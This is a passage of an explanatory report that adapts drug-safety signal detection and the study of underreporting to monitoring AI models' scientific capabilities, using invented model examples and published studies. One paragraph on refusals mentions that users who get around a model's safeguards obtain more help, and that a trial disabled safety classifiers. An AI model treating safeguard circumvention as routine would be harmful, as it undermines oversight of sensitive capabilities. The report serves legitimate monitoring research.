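Some analysts try to guard against false signals by using several algorithms. The acoltremon study counted an event as a signal only if four different algorithms flagged it. This is stricter than using one, but the four results aren't independent because they all come from the same reports. If those reports are duplicates or come from one enthusiastic laboratory, all four algorithms will be wrong.

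### Shrinkage

The ratio of observed to expected reports is unreliable when counts are small. Suppose the expected count for some combination of model and task is 0.1, and one report arrives. That is ten times the expected count, the same ratio as 100 reports where 10 were expected, but chance could easily explain the one report and not the 100. *Challenges and Opportunities of Real-World Data*, the analysis plan for a study of multiple sclerosis drugs, warns that chance occurrences of a rare event easily create false positives.

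Shrinkage pulls estimates from small counts towards no effect. The information component does this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. This reduces the ratio for the single report from 10 to 1.5/0.6, or 2.5, but the ratio for the 100 reports falls only to 100.5/10.5, or 9.6.

The choice of 0.5 has a statistical interpretation. The analyst assumes that each combination of drug and event has a true ratio λ, and that the observed count n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Before looking at n, she uses a gamma distribution with parameters α and β to describe which values of λ are plausible. After she sees n, the mean of her updated distribution is (n + α)/(E + β). When both parameters are 0.5, this is the ratio used in the information component. If she sets both to the same larger value, she starts out more confident that λ is near 1 and needs more reports to change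 her estimate.

The empirical Bayes method estimates this starting distribution from the database. If most of the thousands of combinations have ratios close to 1, an unusual ratio is probably noise, and the method shrinks it strongly toward 1. With α and β at 4, for example, the estimate would be 16/9.33, or 1.7, for Model X and 1.2 for the single report. The US Food and Drug Administration's main algorithm, the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, combines two gamma distributions, one for ordinary combinations and one for signals.

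Even two may be too few. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance*, plotted the ratios for a group of cholesterol drugs and found one peak at zero, another near 1 and several smaller ones above 1. They propose starting distributions that can take such shapes. They also want monitors to report how strong a signal is and how certain they are, not only whether it exists. For example, two combinations can both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other with an interval of 1.45 to 1.65. A monitor who reports both only as "signals" leaves out that the second estimate is much more certain.

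A new database of AI reports would have too few combinations to estimate a starting distribution well. The fixed 0.5 would be a reasonable choice for the first year or two, since anyone can check it by hand.

### Many tests and repeated tests

A database with 20 models and 100 kinds of task has 2,000 combinations to test. Even if no model were better than any other at any task, a chi-squared threshold of 4 would produce up to about 45 false alarms in which a model seemed unusually good. The other two conditions would remove some of them.

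Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, describe the large number of associations tested at once as a common limitation of these databases. One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to a chosen fraction of all the alarms raised. If that fraction is 5%, the analyst ranks the m combinations from lowest to highest P value, finds the last one whose P value is no more than 0.05 × rank/m, and keeps it and every combination ranked before it. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, adds this procedure to the usual three conditions.

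The result for Model X has a P value of about 0.003. In a search through 2,000 combinations, it would survive this correction only if at least 120 combinations survived. The twelve reports are therefore fairly good evidence if the monitor had asked about Model X and rescues in advance, but poor evidence if they were the most striking result in the whole database.

Whether a monitor should correct for multiple comparisons depends on how much work or harm a false alarm would cause. If following up means sending twelve emails, she can tolerate many false alarms, and a strict correction would hide real signals to save her very little work. She should apply the correction before she publishes a finding or asks a developer to restrict a model.

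Testing the same combination repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a monitor retests the table each week as new reports arrive, a false alarm becomes more likely over time. With a 5% test, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced tests and about 25% after 20. Sequential tests deal with this by setting a higher threshold in advance for the whole period. *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare* (Arnaud, 2017) lists them among the methods that researchers have tried on healthcare databases. One widely used version, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, calculates n × ln(n/E) − (n − E) after each new report when the observed count n exceeds the expected count E.

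Suppose 2% of the reports on earlier models were rescues, and a monitor plans to follow a new model for 500 reports. At the earlier rate, she would expect 10 rescues. For a total false-alarm risk of 5%, the threshold is about 3.5. If 6% of the new reports are rescues and they arrive evenly, she will have seen six after 100 reports, when she expected two, and the formula gives 2.6. After 150 reports she will have seen nine, when she expected three. The formula then gives 3.9, which is above the threshold, so she can raise the alarm without waiting for the remaining 350 reports.

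This calculation treats the 2% as exact. If it comes from 20 rescues in 1,000 reports, the true share could easily be 3%, and then the ninth rescue gives only 1.7. Anyone monitoring AI would have to allow for this uncertainty, because at first all their baselines would be based on small numbers.

### How one signal hides another

Disproportionality compares each product with all the others, so one extreme product can make the others look normal. Monitors call this masking. Suppose that 9 of the 20 rescues in the second row of the example belong to Model Y, which has 200 reports, so its share is 4.5%. The other models, including Model X, have 23 rescues in 1,000 reports, or 2.3%. Model Y's PRR is 1.96, so it narrowly fails the screen. Without Model X, the comparison group has 11 rescues in 800 reports. Model Y then passes, with a PRR of 3.3 and a chi-squared of 6.5.

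*A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect* (Maignen, Hauben and Dogné, 2017) expresses this as a masking ratio, the factor by which a product's PRR changes when the analyst removes the masking product. If the masking product has m cases in M reports, and the rest of the comparison group has r cases in R reports, the ratio is (1 + m/r)/(1 + M/R). For Model Y it is (1 + 12/11)/(1 + 200/800), or 1.67. A computer can calculate the ratio for every pair of products and show the analyst which ones to remove.

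Masking can make a harmful drug look protective. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a 2026 study of drugs and bone death, included 34 comparison drugs that should have had odds ratios near 1. Their median was 0.16, because a few groups of drugs accounted for so many of the cases. A drug that truly doubled the odds would have had an odds ratio of only about 0.3. Removing 571,815 reports on the main masking drugs raised the median to 0.44, still far below 1.

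Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses*, studied nearly 50,000 combinations of drugs and events in two databases. In the EMA's database, EudraVigilance, another product masked about 60% of them at least slightly, but important masking was rare and mostly affected events with few reports. Removing the strongest masking products from the analysis still revealed 974 new statistical signals, some of them real. A new database of AI reports would probably suffer more from masking, because it would have few reports of most events and two or three companies' models would dominate it.

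A sudden surge of reports has the same effect. *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* found that the surge in reports on COVID-19 vaccines made some automated signals disappear, nearly always for reactions linked to those vaccines. New signals also appeared, mostly for unrelated reactions, because these now made up a smaller share of the reports used for comparison. The launch of a popular AI model could distort signals in this way within days, especially if publicity brings in many similar reports.

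Choosing a better comparison group makes patterns easier to find. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (Ferrajolo, 2018) recommends separating children by age, and removing vaccine reports when the reaction is typically reported after vaccination. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* mentions a similar suggestion, to leave out chemotherapy when studying whether other drugs cause vomiting. For AI, a monitor could make separate tables for novices and experienced scientists, and repeat each analysis without the model that has the most reports.

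### How well the methods find known reactions

When Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports, it produced 481 signals in 1996–1998. Of these, 70% were reactions doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation. The high share of known reactions means that the method mostly finds real effects, but also that an analyst has to sort through many known reactions to find a new one.

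A harder test is whether statistics would have found a reaction before regulators did. The EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied a PRR screen to old reports on 191 products. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 important reactions were added to the official product information for those products.

| Result of the screen | Important reactions | Share |
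|---|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised the problem | 217 | 54% |
| Flagged afterwards | 79 | 20% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 27% |

The early flags came 2.45 years ahead on average, which is a long time when a drug is injuring people. However, reviewers would have had to evaluate about seven statistical signals for each early success, and an early flag helps only if someone acts on it. The EMA concluded that the screen should supplement other methods, not replace them.

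In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) tested the American database on reactions that were new in 2013. They collected 62 drug-reaction pairs that the Food and Drug Administration had added to drug labels that year, and 75 pairs with no known link. They calculated the agency's usual score from the reports available at the end of each earlier year. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

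The area was 0.70 about five years before the label changes, 0.77 about one year before, and 0.81 with all the data. Some of the reports in the full data may have come in after the warnings, which would inflate the last figure a little. Even with all the data, the median score of the real reactions was only 1.65, so a threshold of 2 would have missed at least half of them. The scores were better at ranking suspicions than at separating real reactions from false ones.

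Results also depend on the test set. *Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* reports areas under the curve of only 0.60 to 0.67 for the information component and the agency's score, using American reports from 2004 to 2009 and two other lists of known reactions. Its own method, which adds pharmacological knowledge, reached 0.63 on one list and 0.71 on the other. The gain is modest, and AI has no comparable body of theory for predicting which models will be good at which laboratory tasks.

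*Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises the work of PROTECT, a European research consortium, which concluded that monitors can choose between the PRR and more complicated statistics mainly on convenience. The choice of threshold matters more, because it determines how early signals appear, how many there are and how much work they cause. PROTECT also found that separate analyses by age group and country worked better than combining the groups into one adjusted figure. A new monitoring body for AI could therefore start with the PRR and a spreadsheet, and spend its money on getting better reports.

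These tests would be hard to repeat for AI because there is no list of laboratory capabilities confirmed independently of the reports. The monitoring body would have to build one from later trials and reproduced results. Nobody could say whether the body's signals were better than guesses until it had several dozen confirmed capabilities and a similar number of failed claims to compare them with.

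### Models that last months

The EMA's screen gave warning an average of 2.45 years earlier for products that can stay on sale for decades, but an AI model may be available for less than a year. If a model collects 25 reports a month and 6% of them are confirmed rescues, it will take two months to reach three cases and eight months to fill the first row of the example, not counting the time the experiments take.

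The time experiments take also biases the comparison against new models. A scientist can report a plainly wrong answer the same afternoon, but confirming a rescue may take six months. Complaints about a new model therefore arrive first, and its share of rescues starts near zero however good it is. An older model with the same abilities will look better because its users have had time to finish their experiments. Monitors can correct for this by comparing models at the same age, for instance by counting only the outcome recorded in each report six months after the user attempted the task, although this delays the comparison.

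The monitor can get more reports to analyze by pooling related models, but this can weaken a signal. Suppose Model X's predecessor, one of the other models in the example, had 4 rescues in 200 reports. Together the two have 16 in 400, or 4%, compared with 2% for the rest. The PRR falls to 2.0 and chi-squared to 3.4, so the pair fails the screen that Model X passed alone. Pooling makes a capability easier to detect if both models have it, but harder if only the newer one does. The monitor should run both analyses and count them as two tests when correcting for multiple testing.

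If the model is withdrawn before the signal is firm, the monitor should go straight to testing its successor on the tasks in the reports.

### Vague categories of task

Drug safety monitors count events with a shared medical vocabulary, but they still have trouble deciding how broad a category should be. Harpaz and colleagues left "hypersensitivity" out of their test set because the term covers too many different reactions. For each remaining event, they wrote a narrow definition of specific terms and a broad one that added more general terms. They recommend the narrow version by default, but when they searched medical articles instead of reports, the broad version did slightly better, with an area under the curve of 0.71 compared with 0.67.

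Laboratory tasks have no such vocabulary. If the categories are as narrow as "rescued a protein that wouldn't dissolve" and "rescued a protein that fell apart", twelve rescues may be spread so thinly that no category reaches three cases. If the only category is "helped with biology", the rescues are hard to notice among thousands of reports about literature searches. Worse, someone who defines the categories after reading the reports can nearly always find one that makes a given model look remarkable.

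A monitoring body could reduce the problem by publishing a vocabulary of several levels before the analysis begins and then testing each model at two fixed levels. The people who code the reports shouldn't see which model each one is about, because a coder who admires Model X may be quicker to call its successes rescues. The EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* similarly advises monitors to use objectively defined criteria, where possible, when they select combinations for investigation.

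### Capabilities that every model shares

A comparison between models can't detect an ability that all of them have. If every leading model learned to rescue stalled experiments in the same year, rescues might make up 6% of the reports on each one. Every PRR would then be 1, so this important change would produce no signal.

Drug monitors face the same problem when they compare medicines of one type with each other. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, a 2026 study, compared drugs that treat attention disorders, and one of them, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis against reports on children in the whole database. This wider comparison could reveal a reaction that all the attention drugs caused, which would be hidden when they were compared only with each other.

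For AI, the wider comparison group would be earlier generations of models. Suppose this year's models have 72 rescues in 1,200 reports and last year's had 18 in 900. The shares are 6% and 2%, so the PRR for the whole generation is 3.0, even if no current model stands out from its rivals. The users have also changed, which weakens the comparison. Perhaps more professional laboratories joined this year, or scientists learned to ask better questions. The monitor can partly check this by repeating the analysis with only the laboratories that reported in both years. She could also ask some of them to give this year's problems to last year's models, if those are still available.

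Even this comparison misses improvement that is equal across all kinds of success. If a new generation doubled the number of successes of every kind, each kind's share of the total would stay the same. To detect the change, a monitor would need true usage counts showing how many tasks people attempted.

### Events that have never happened before

Some reports deserve attention even when there is only one. If Model X had the only report of some achievement in the database of 1,200, its PRR and odds ratio would be undefined because both would require dividing by zero. Its information component would be 1.17, with a lower limit of about −2.6, far from a signal. The viral enzyme system that Claude's agents found was one event of this kind. Counting reports can't show whether it matters, because that depends on the biology and on how well the evidence supports that one account.

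The EMA handles the equivalent problem in medicines by keeping a list of designated medical events, which are inherently serious conditions often caused by medicines. According to the EMA's *Signal management* page, the list is a safety net that draws attention to reports of these conditions whatever the statistics show. It leaves out conditions that are common in the general population.

A monitoring body for AI could write a similar list of designated capabilities. It might include a beginner completing a procedure that normally takes years of training, or an AI system running a series of experiments from start to finish without help. A single credible report of anything on the list would go to an assessor within days, while the model was still available for a rechallenge.

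The list would contain only achievements that someone had already imagined, so it would miss the most surprising capabilities. Anyone who reads incoming reports should therefore also be able to send one to an assessor by writing a sentence about why it seems new. This would waste some time, but assessors shouldn't wait for two more reports to satisfy the screening rule when one is the first of its kind.

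## Underreporting and other distortions

A statistical screen can only use the reports people file, and most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Researchers estimate how many are missed by comparing filed reports with the reactions they find when they search hospital records or question every patient. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

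That range makes it risky to correct a count with a single multiplier. The correct multiplier is about 17 if 94% of cases are missing, but below 6 if 82% are missing and 50 if 98% are. The researchers' searches may also have missed some reactions, in which case the true gap is larger.

Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In five of the general practice studies, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five of the hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. In nineteen studies that each followed one serious reaction to one drug, the median was 85%.

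Other estimates vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national monitoring programme. In one Australian hospital, staff reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese study of cancer drugs, found 160 reactions by active monitoring and 50 through ordinary reports in the same period. If all 50 were among the 160, staff reported 31% of the reactions, including three quarters of the severe ones but only about one in six of the mild ones.

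Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI. Making one would require counting every success and failure in a group of laboratories and then checking how many became public.

### Why doctors do not report

In 1976 the British drug safety researcher W.H.W. Inman proposed a list of reasons for underreporting, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Others have since added to it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) looked for these reasons in 65 studies, mostly surveys of doctors, pharmacists and nurses.

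| Reason | What it means | Studies that found it | Typical share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time, postponing, forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that serious reactions are already known when a drug goes on sale | 46% | 29% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
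| Insecurity | Believing that it is nearly impossible to know whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after sending a report | 9% | 29% |

The two columns of percentages can differ a lot. For example, few studies mention lack of feedback, but in those that do, typically about three in ten respondents give it as a reason for not reporting. Survey response rates ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Doctors who don't file reports may well also skip surveys about reporting, but none of the 65 studies described the people who hadn't answered.

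Januskiene, Segec and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,918 patients, carers and health professionals across Europe for *What are the patients' and health care professionals' understanding and behaviors*. The most common reason for not reporting a drug reaction, given by 35%, was that it was already known. This would be a particular problem with AI, because the number of reports could fall simply because a capability had become ordinary. A biologist might report in January that a model had fixed her cloning reaction, but by December she might get such help every week and no longer think it worth mentioning.

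### When a ratio survives underreporting

Underreporting doesn't bias a disproportionality analysis if users report the same fraction of every kind of event. In the invented example of Model X, rescues made up 12 of its 200 reports and 20 of the 1,000 reports on other models, which gave a PRR of 3.0. If users reported 6% of every kind of event, there were about 200 rescues among 3,333 actual events for Model X, and 333 among 16,667 for the others. Rescues still make up 6% of events for Model X and 2% for the others, so the PRR is still 3.0.

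Some kinds of uneven reporting are harmless too. Let r₁ and r₂ be the fractions of rescues and of other events that Model X's users report, and r₃ and r₄ the same fractions for users of other models. The reporting odds ratio is then the true odds ratio multiplied by (r₁ × r₄)/(r₂ × r₃). If Model X's users report everything twice as often, r₁ and r₂ both double and the multiplier stays the same. It also stays the same if users of every model become twice as likely to report a rescue. In that case, though, the PRR would fall from 3.0 to 2.9.

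The multiplier changes when people become more likely to report one combination of model and event. Suppose a popular story about Model X makes its users twice as likely to report a rescue, while its capability and all other reporting stay the same. Model X now has 24 rescues in 212 reports, or 11.3%, and its PRR rises to about 5.7. The 95% interval is 3.2 to 10.1, which excludes the original 3.0. The interval accounts only for chance, so extra reports of this kind make a wrong estimate look more certain.

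Publicity alone could create a signal. If Model X were no better than average, with 4 rescues in 200 reports, and publicity tripled its rescue reports, it would have 12 in 208 and a PRR of 2.9.

### Publicity

Publicity had an effect of about this size on reports of muscle breakdown among people taking statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. In *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008) calculated the expected number of cases by multiplying the rate of hospital admissions for this condition, taken from a study of patients, by national use of the drugs. They then compared this with the number of reports the FDA had received. After a warning letter to doctors about one statin, cerivastatin, the estimated share of its cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0%.

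The share of cases reported also differed between drugs, from 5.0% for atorvastatin to 31.2% for cerivastatin. Even if the two drugs had been equally dangerous, cerivastatin would have produced about six times as many reports of muscle breakdown for the same amount of use.

*Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) lists several other studies that found such effects. In one, FDA warnings about statins increased reports of the reactions they named but not reports on statins overall, which is the pattern that distorts a PRR. In Australia, the reporting odds ratios for a sleeping pill rose after media coverage linked it to amnesia and strange behaviour during sleep.

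Their own results suggest otherwise. They studied 100 drugs with FDA alerts and, for 43 of them, could assign a sham alert five quarters earlier as a control. Over the following six months, reports rose by 50% or more after seven of the real alerts and seven of the sham ones. For 61 drug-reaction pairs, reports rose that much after 10 real alerts and 14 sham ones.

This is good evidence that an official alert doesn't usually cause a lasting jump in reports. It is weaker evidence about short bursts, because the comparison seems to leave out the quarter of the alert itself. The sham alerts also came earlier in each drug's life, when the number of reports may still have been growing for other reasons, which would hide an effect of the real alerts. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, a company with its own platform for analysing the FDA's reports, so they had some interest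 in showing that the data were sound.

It seems that most official warnings change little but a few change a lot, and that a monitor can't tell in advance which ones will. Publicity about AI is probably more like the media coverage of the sleeping pill than a routine alert, because companies promote good results and users share them.

Attention can also spread to similar products, which *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders* calls the ripple effect. If a story about one company's model makes users of every current model report more rescues, comparisons among those models will still be fairly reliable, but comparisons with last year's models won't be, because users paid less attention to rescues then.

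### The claimed peak after launch

In 1984, J.C.P. Weber described how reports on a group of anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain rose for about two years and then fell quickly. Many researchers call this pattern the Weber effect and assume it applies to new drugs in general, but Weber wrote that the decline came from mild reactions, while doctors went on reporting serious ones at a steady rate. British guidelines at the time also asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for their first two years, which may explain the timing of the peak.

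Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues' *The Weber Effect* (2014), from the same company, found little sign of a general peak in 334,984 American reports on 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters of a year and then stayed level. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test, only six showed a statistically clear decline after the second year.

They had no figures on how many people took each drug. If use kept growing while reports stayed level, each patient had become less likely to generate a report, which would be a kind of Weber effect after all. However, they cite a related study that accounted for use and found no such pattern. *Diverging Safety Signals*, which examined three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy in Europe, found the peak in reports for only one of them.

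An early peak in reports can also reflect a real peak in reactions. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* shows that reactions to the arthritis drug iguratimod were most frequent just after its launch in Japan and became rarer after its maker issued warnings and promoted safer use. The company tracked reactions among all the patients who took the drug, so a change in doctors' willingness to report is a less likely explanation for the trend.

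The evidence justifies recording what was happening at a product's launch, but not applying a standard correction for the product's age. In Japan, company representatives visit doctors every two to four weeks during a drug's first six months on sale, according to *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*. An AI developer that gives selected laboratories early access and asks for their stories does something similar. Since a model may be on sale for less than a year, the launch period could account for most of the reports about it.

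### How missing failures mislead

Suppose scientists try a model on 100 laboratory problems and it solves 20 of them. They report half of the successes and 5% of the failures. The database then has 10 successes and 4 failures, so the model seems to succeed 71% of the time even though its true rate is 20%.

In general, if users report a share s of successes and a share f of failures, the apparent odds of success are the true odds multiplied by s/f. In this example s/f is 10, so true odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, become 2.5. With the same reporting habits, other success rates would look like this:

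| True success rate | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 60% | 94% |

If a model's true success rate doubled from 20% to 40%, its success rate in the database would rise only from 71% to 87%. Missing failures therefore make every model look good and make real progress hard to see.

A monitor who knew s/f could correct the distortion by dividing the apparent odds of success by it, but monitors will rarely know it precisely enough. If s/f could be anything from 2 to 20, an apparent success rate of 71% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 56%.

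Comparisons between models are safer if their users have similar reporting habits. But suppose two models both succeed 20% of the time, and one developer runs a campaign for success stories that doubles s for its own model. That model's apparent success rate will be 83%, compared with 71% for its rival.

### Why scientists might hide or advertise AI results

Scientists have most of the same reasons as doctors for not reporting, plus some specific to their work with AI. Nobody seems to have measured how strong these reasons are, but we can often guess which reports each one prevents.

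Competition discourages laboratories and companies from reporting their most valuable successes with AI. A laboratory that finds a model unusually good at predicting which crystals will grow may not report it until it has published, and a company may never report it. The most important cases may therefore be the hardest to find, unlike in the Chinese study of cancer drugs, where staff were much more likely to report severe reactions than mild ones.

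Some researchers also conceal their use of AI because a supervisor disapproves or because they want the credit for an idea. Others may fear losing access. Someone who got detailed help with a sensitive virology procedure might not report it because she expects the developer to suspend her account, which would leave safety monitors unaware of a capability they would want to know about. A scientist with early access to an unreleased model may keep quiet about its failures because she worries that she won't be invited again if she complains publicly.

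Developers benefit from good news and can easily publish one customer's success while leaving out twenty disappointments. Drug makers also benefit when their products look safe, and a legal duty to pass on reports has not always been enough to make them report honestly. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators.

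Refusals also complicate the count. If a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gives good answers to 30 of the other 40, its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. An ordinary user gets the 30% rate, but someone who found a way around the safeguards could get a rate closer to 75%, if the refused requests were about as hard as the rest. Active Site switched off the models' safety classifiers for its trial of novices, so a public database could show less capability than the trial did even if the models were identical.

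For everyday tasks, a database of voluntary reports would probably make AI look better than it is, because people enjoy sharing successes and find failures dull. For commercially valuable or dangerous tasks, it could easily make AI look worse than it is.

### How well people judge AI's help

A scientist who reports everything honestly may still be wrong about how much the model helped her. The best-known evidence comes from a software study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin toss decided whether a developer could use AI on each task.

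The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the saving had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%, so they were even further off.

METR, which ran the study that found the slowdown, began a larger one with newer tools in August 2025. According to METR (2026), AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

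METR calls these numbers only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Although the trial was randomized, participants chose which tasks to submit, so it missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and its estimates are probably too low.

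The developers also judged their own speed poorly, and METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. That lesson still comes from 16 people in one line of work, and the error may be smaller now that AI helps more. But those developers finished a typical task in about two hours, while a biologist who waits three months for a result has much less opportunity to learn how accurate her estimates are.

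Hong and colleagues report that between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. If both groups started with similar expectations, they can't both have moved towards the truth. The trial's results were too uncertain to show which group was closer. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

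The same person could therefore have filed an enthusiastic report in week two and a lukewarm one in week eight. Since the software developers were too positive and these novices may have become too negative, a monitor can't correct such opinions by adjusting them all the same way. Monitors would do better to ask reporters for facts they can look up, such as dates, hours and the number of failed attempts, and for a prediction written before the work begins.

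### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

A monitor with two separate sources can use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a reporting website has 40 confirmed rescues and a search of published papers finds 30, with 6 cases in both. The website therefore had 6 of the 30 cases in the papers, or 20%. If it also had 20% of all the cases there are, the total is 40/0.2, or 200. This simple estimate tends to be too high in small samples, so statisticians often use Chapman's version:

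N = (40 + 1)(30 + 1)/(6 + 1) − 1 ≈ 181

The two sources together contain 64 different cases, so about 117 appear in neither. The uncertainty is large, with an approximate 95% interval from 80 to 281.

That interval assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a case found in one source is no more likely than any other case to appear in the second. This assumption is often false. A scientist who publishes a paper may also report the case on the website, or a news story may prompt both the paper and the report. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. If the sources shared 12 cases instead of 6, the estimate would be 97.

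The sources don't have to influence each other for this to happen. Suppose there are 400 rescues, 100 spectacular and 300 dull. The website catches 30 spectacular ones and 10 dull ones, and the papers contain 20 spectacular ones and 10 dull ones. Within each group, the two sources are independent. The two sources would share about six spectacular cases and almost no dull ones, so the monitor would again calculate roughly 180 rescues, less than half the true number. AI reports are likely to have this problem because a striking success attracts attention everywhere.

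Other mistakes push the estimate up. If people who have published a result feel no need to report it, the overlap might fall to 3, which raises the estimate to 317. An analyst may also fail to recognise that two entries describe the same case, and one missed match would raise the estimate from 181 to 211. Missed matches are a serious risk if reporters leave out names and details.

The best protection is to make one source a random sample. If a monitor questioned laboratories at random and found 30 of the 400 rescues, she would expect about 3 of them to be among the website's 40, however much the website favoured spectacular cases. The simple formula then gives 40 × 30/3, which is the correct 400. With so few matches the estimate would be very uncertain, but the website's preference for spectacular cases would not make it systematically too low. If neither source is random, the monitor should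 treat the result as a rough guide and state whether she expects it to be too high or too low.

### What could bring in more reports

García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which workshops or lectures for doctors raised the number of reports, but the effect faded, so they recommend repeating the sessions. For laboratory AI, reminders would probably be more useful than lectures, because the scientist has to come back months later with a result. An automatic message on the agreed date would address forgetting, but not embarrassment or secrecy.

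Feedback takes few resources and is worth trying early. In return for her time, a reporter could learn whether anyone else had seen the same thing, what an assessor concluded and whether the model gave the same advice in new sessions. But García-Abeijon and colleagues' figures show only that people cite a lack of feedback as a reason for not reporting, not how much providing it would change reporting rates.

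*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* notes that payments, education or both have increased reporting by hospital doctors. A body monitoring AI could pay a small fixed sum for each completed follow-up, whatever the outcome. Paying for success stories would worsen the underreporting of failures and encourage exaggeration.

Protecting the people who report matters most when their reports are sensitive. Developers could promise in writing not to suspend anyone for reporting a capability in good faith through an approved channel, and an independent body could withhold reporters' names from developers. These measures would not help a scientist who is hiding her AI use from her supervisor, unless the reports were also kept from the supervisor.

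A legal duty to report does not eliminate underreporting. Doctors and pharmacists in Switzerland must report certain drug reactions, but underreporting persists there, according to *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026). One likely reason is that a doctor can't be asked about an unreported reaction if no one else knows it occurred.

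A rule that requires people to report failures would therefore work better if they had to register each attempt before knowing the result. Suppose laboratories register 30 attempts, of which 6 succeed, 21 fail and 3 never get an update. The success rate must be between 20% and 30%, depending on what happened to the missing three. That range is much more informative than the 71% from volunteered reports. But METR's experience suggests that people will hold back some attempts if they can choose which to register, so the choice should be random or automatic. Registration also takes time, so it suits a few dozen willing laboratories better than it suits every user.

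Any of these measures would change the number of reports, and that change could look like a signal. In Germany, reports on drugs for attention disorders rose between 2017 and 2018, and *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* attributes the increase mainly to new rules that required companies to pass on non-serious cases. A monitor who introduces reminders or payments should start them at different times in different laboratories. If reported successes then jump only where the reminders have started, the reminders, not the model, are the likely cause.

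## Usage records, surveys and panels of laboratories

A monitor can choose a group of people in advance and find out what happened to all of them, instead of waiting for reports. Drug safety specialists call this active surveillance and do it with insurance records and questionnaires. Because they know how many people took the drug, they can calculate a rate.

### Sentinel

A 2007 US law required the FDA to set up an active system for monitoring medicines. After a pilot, the FDA officially launched the full system, Sentinel, in February 2016. Sentinel relies mainly on insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. For example, *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants*, a study of blood thinners, used claims from four national commercial insurers and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people with low incomes. The claims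 link each patient's filled prescriptions to their diagnoses and procedures for as long as they stay with the insurer.

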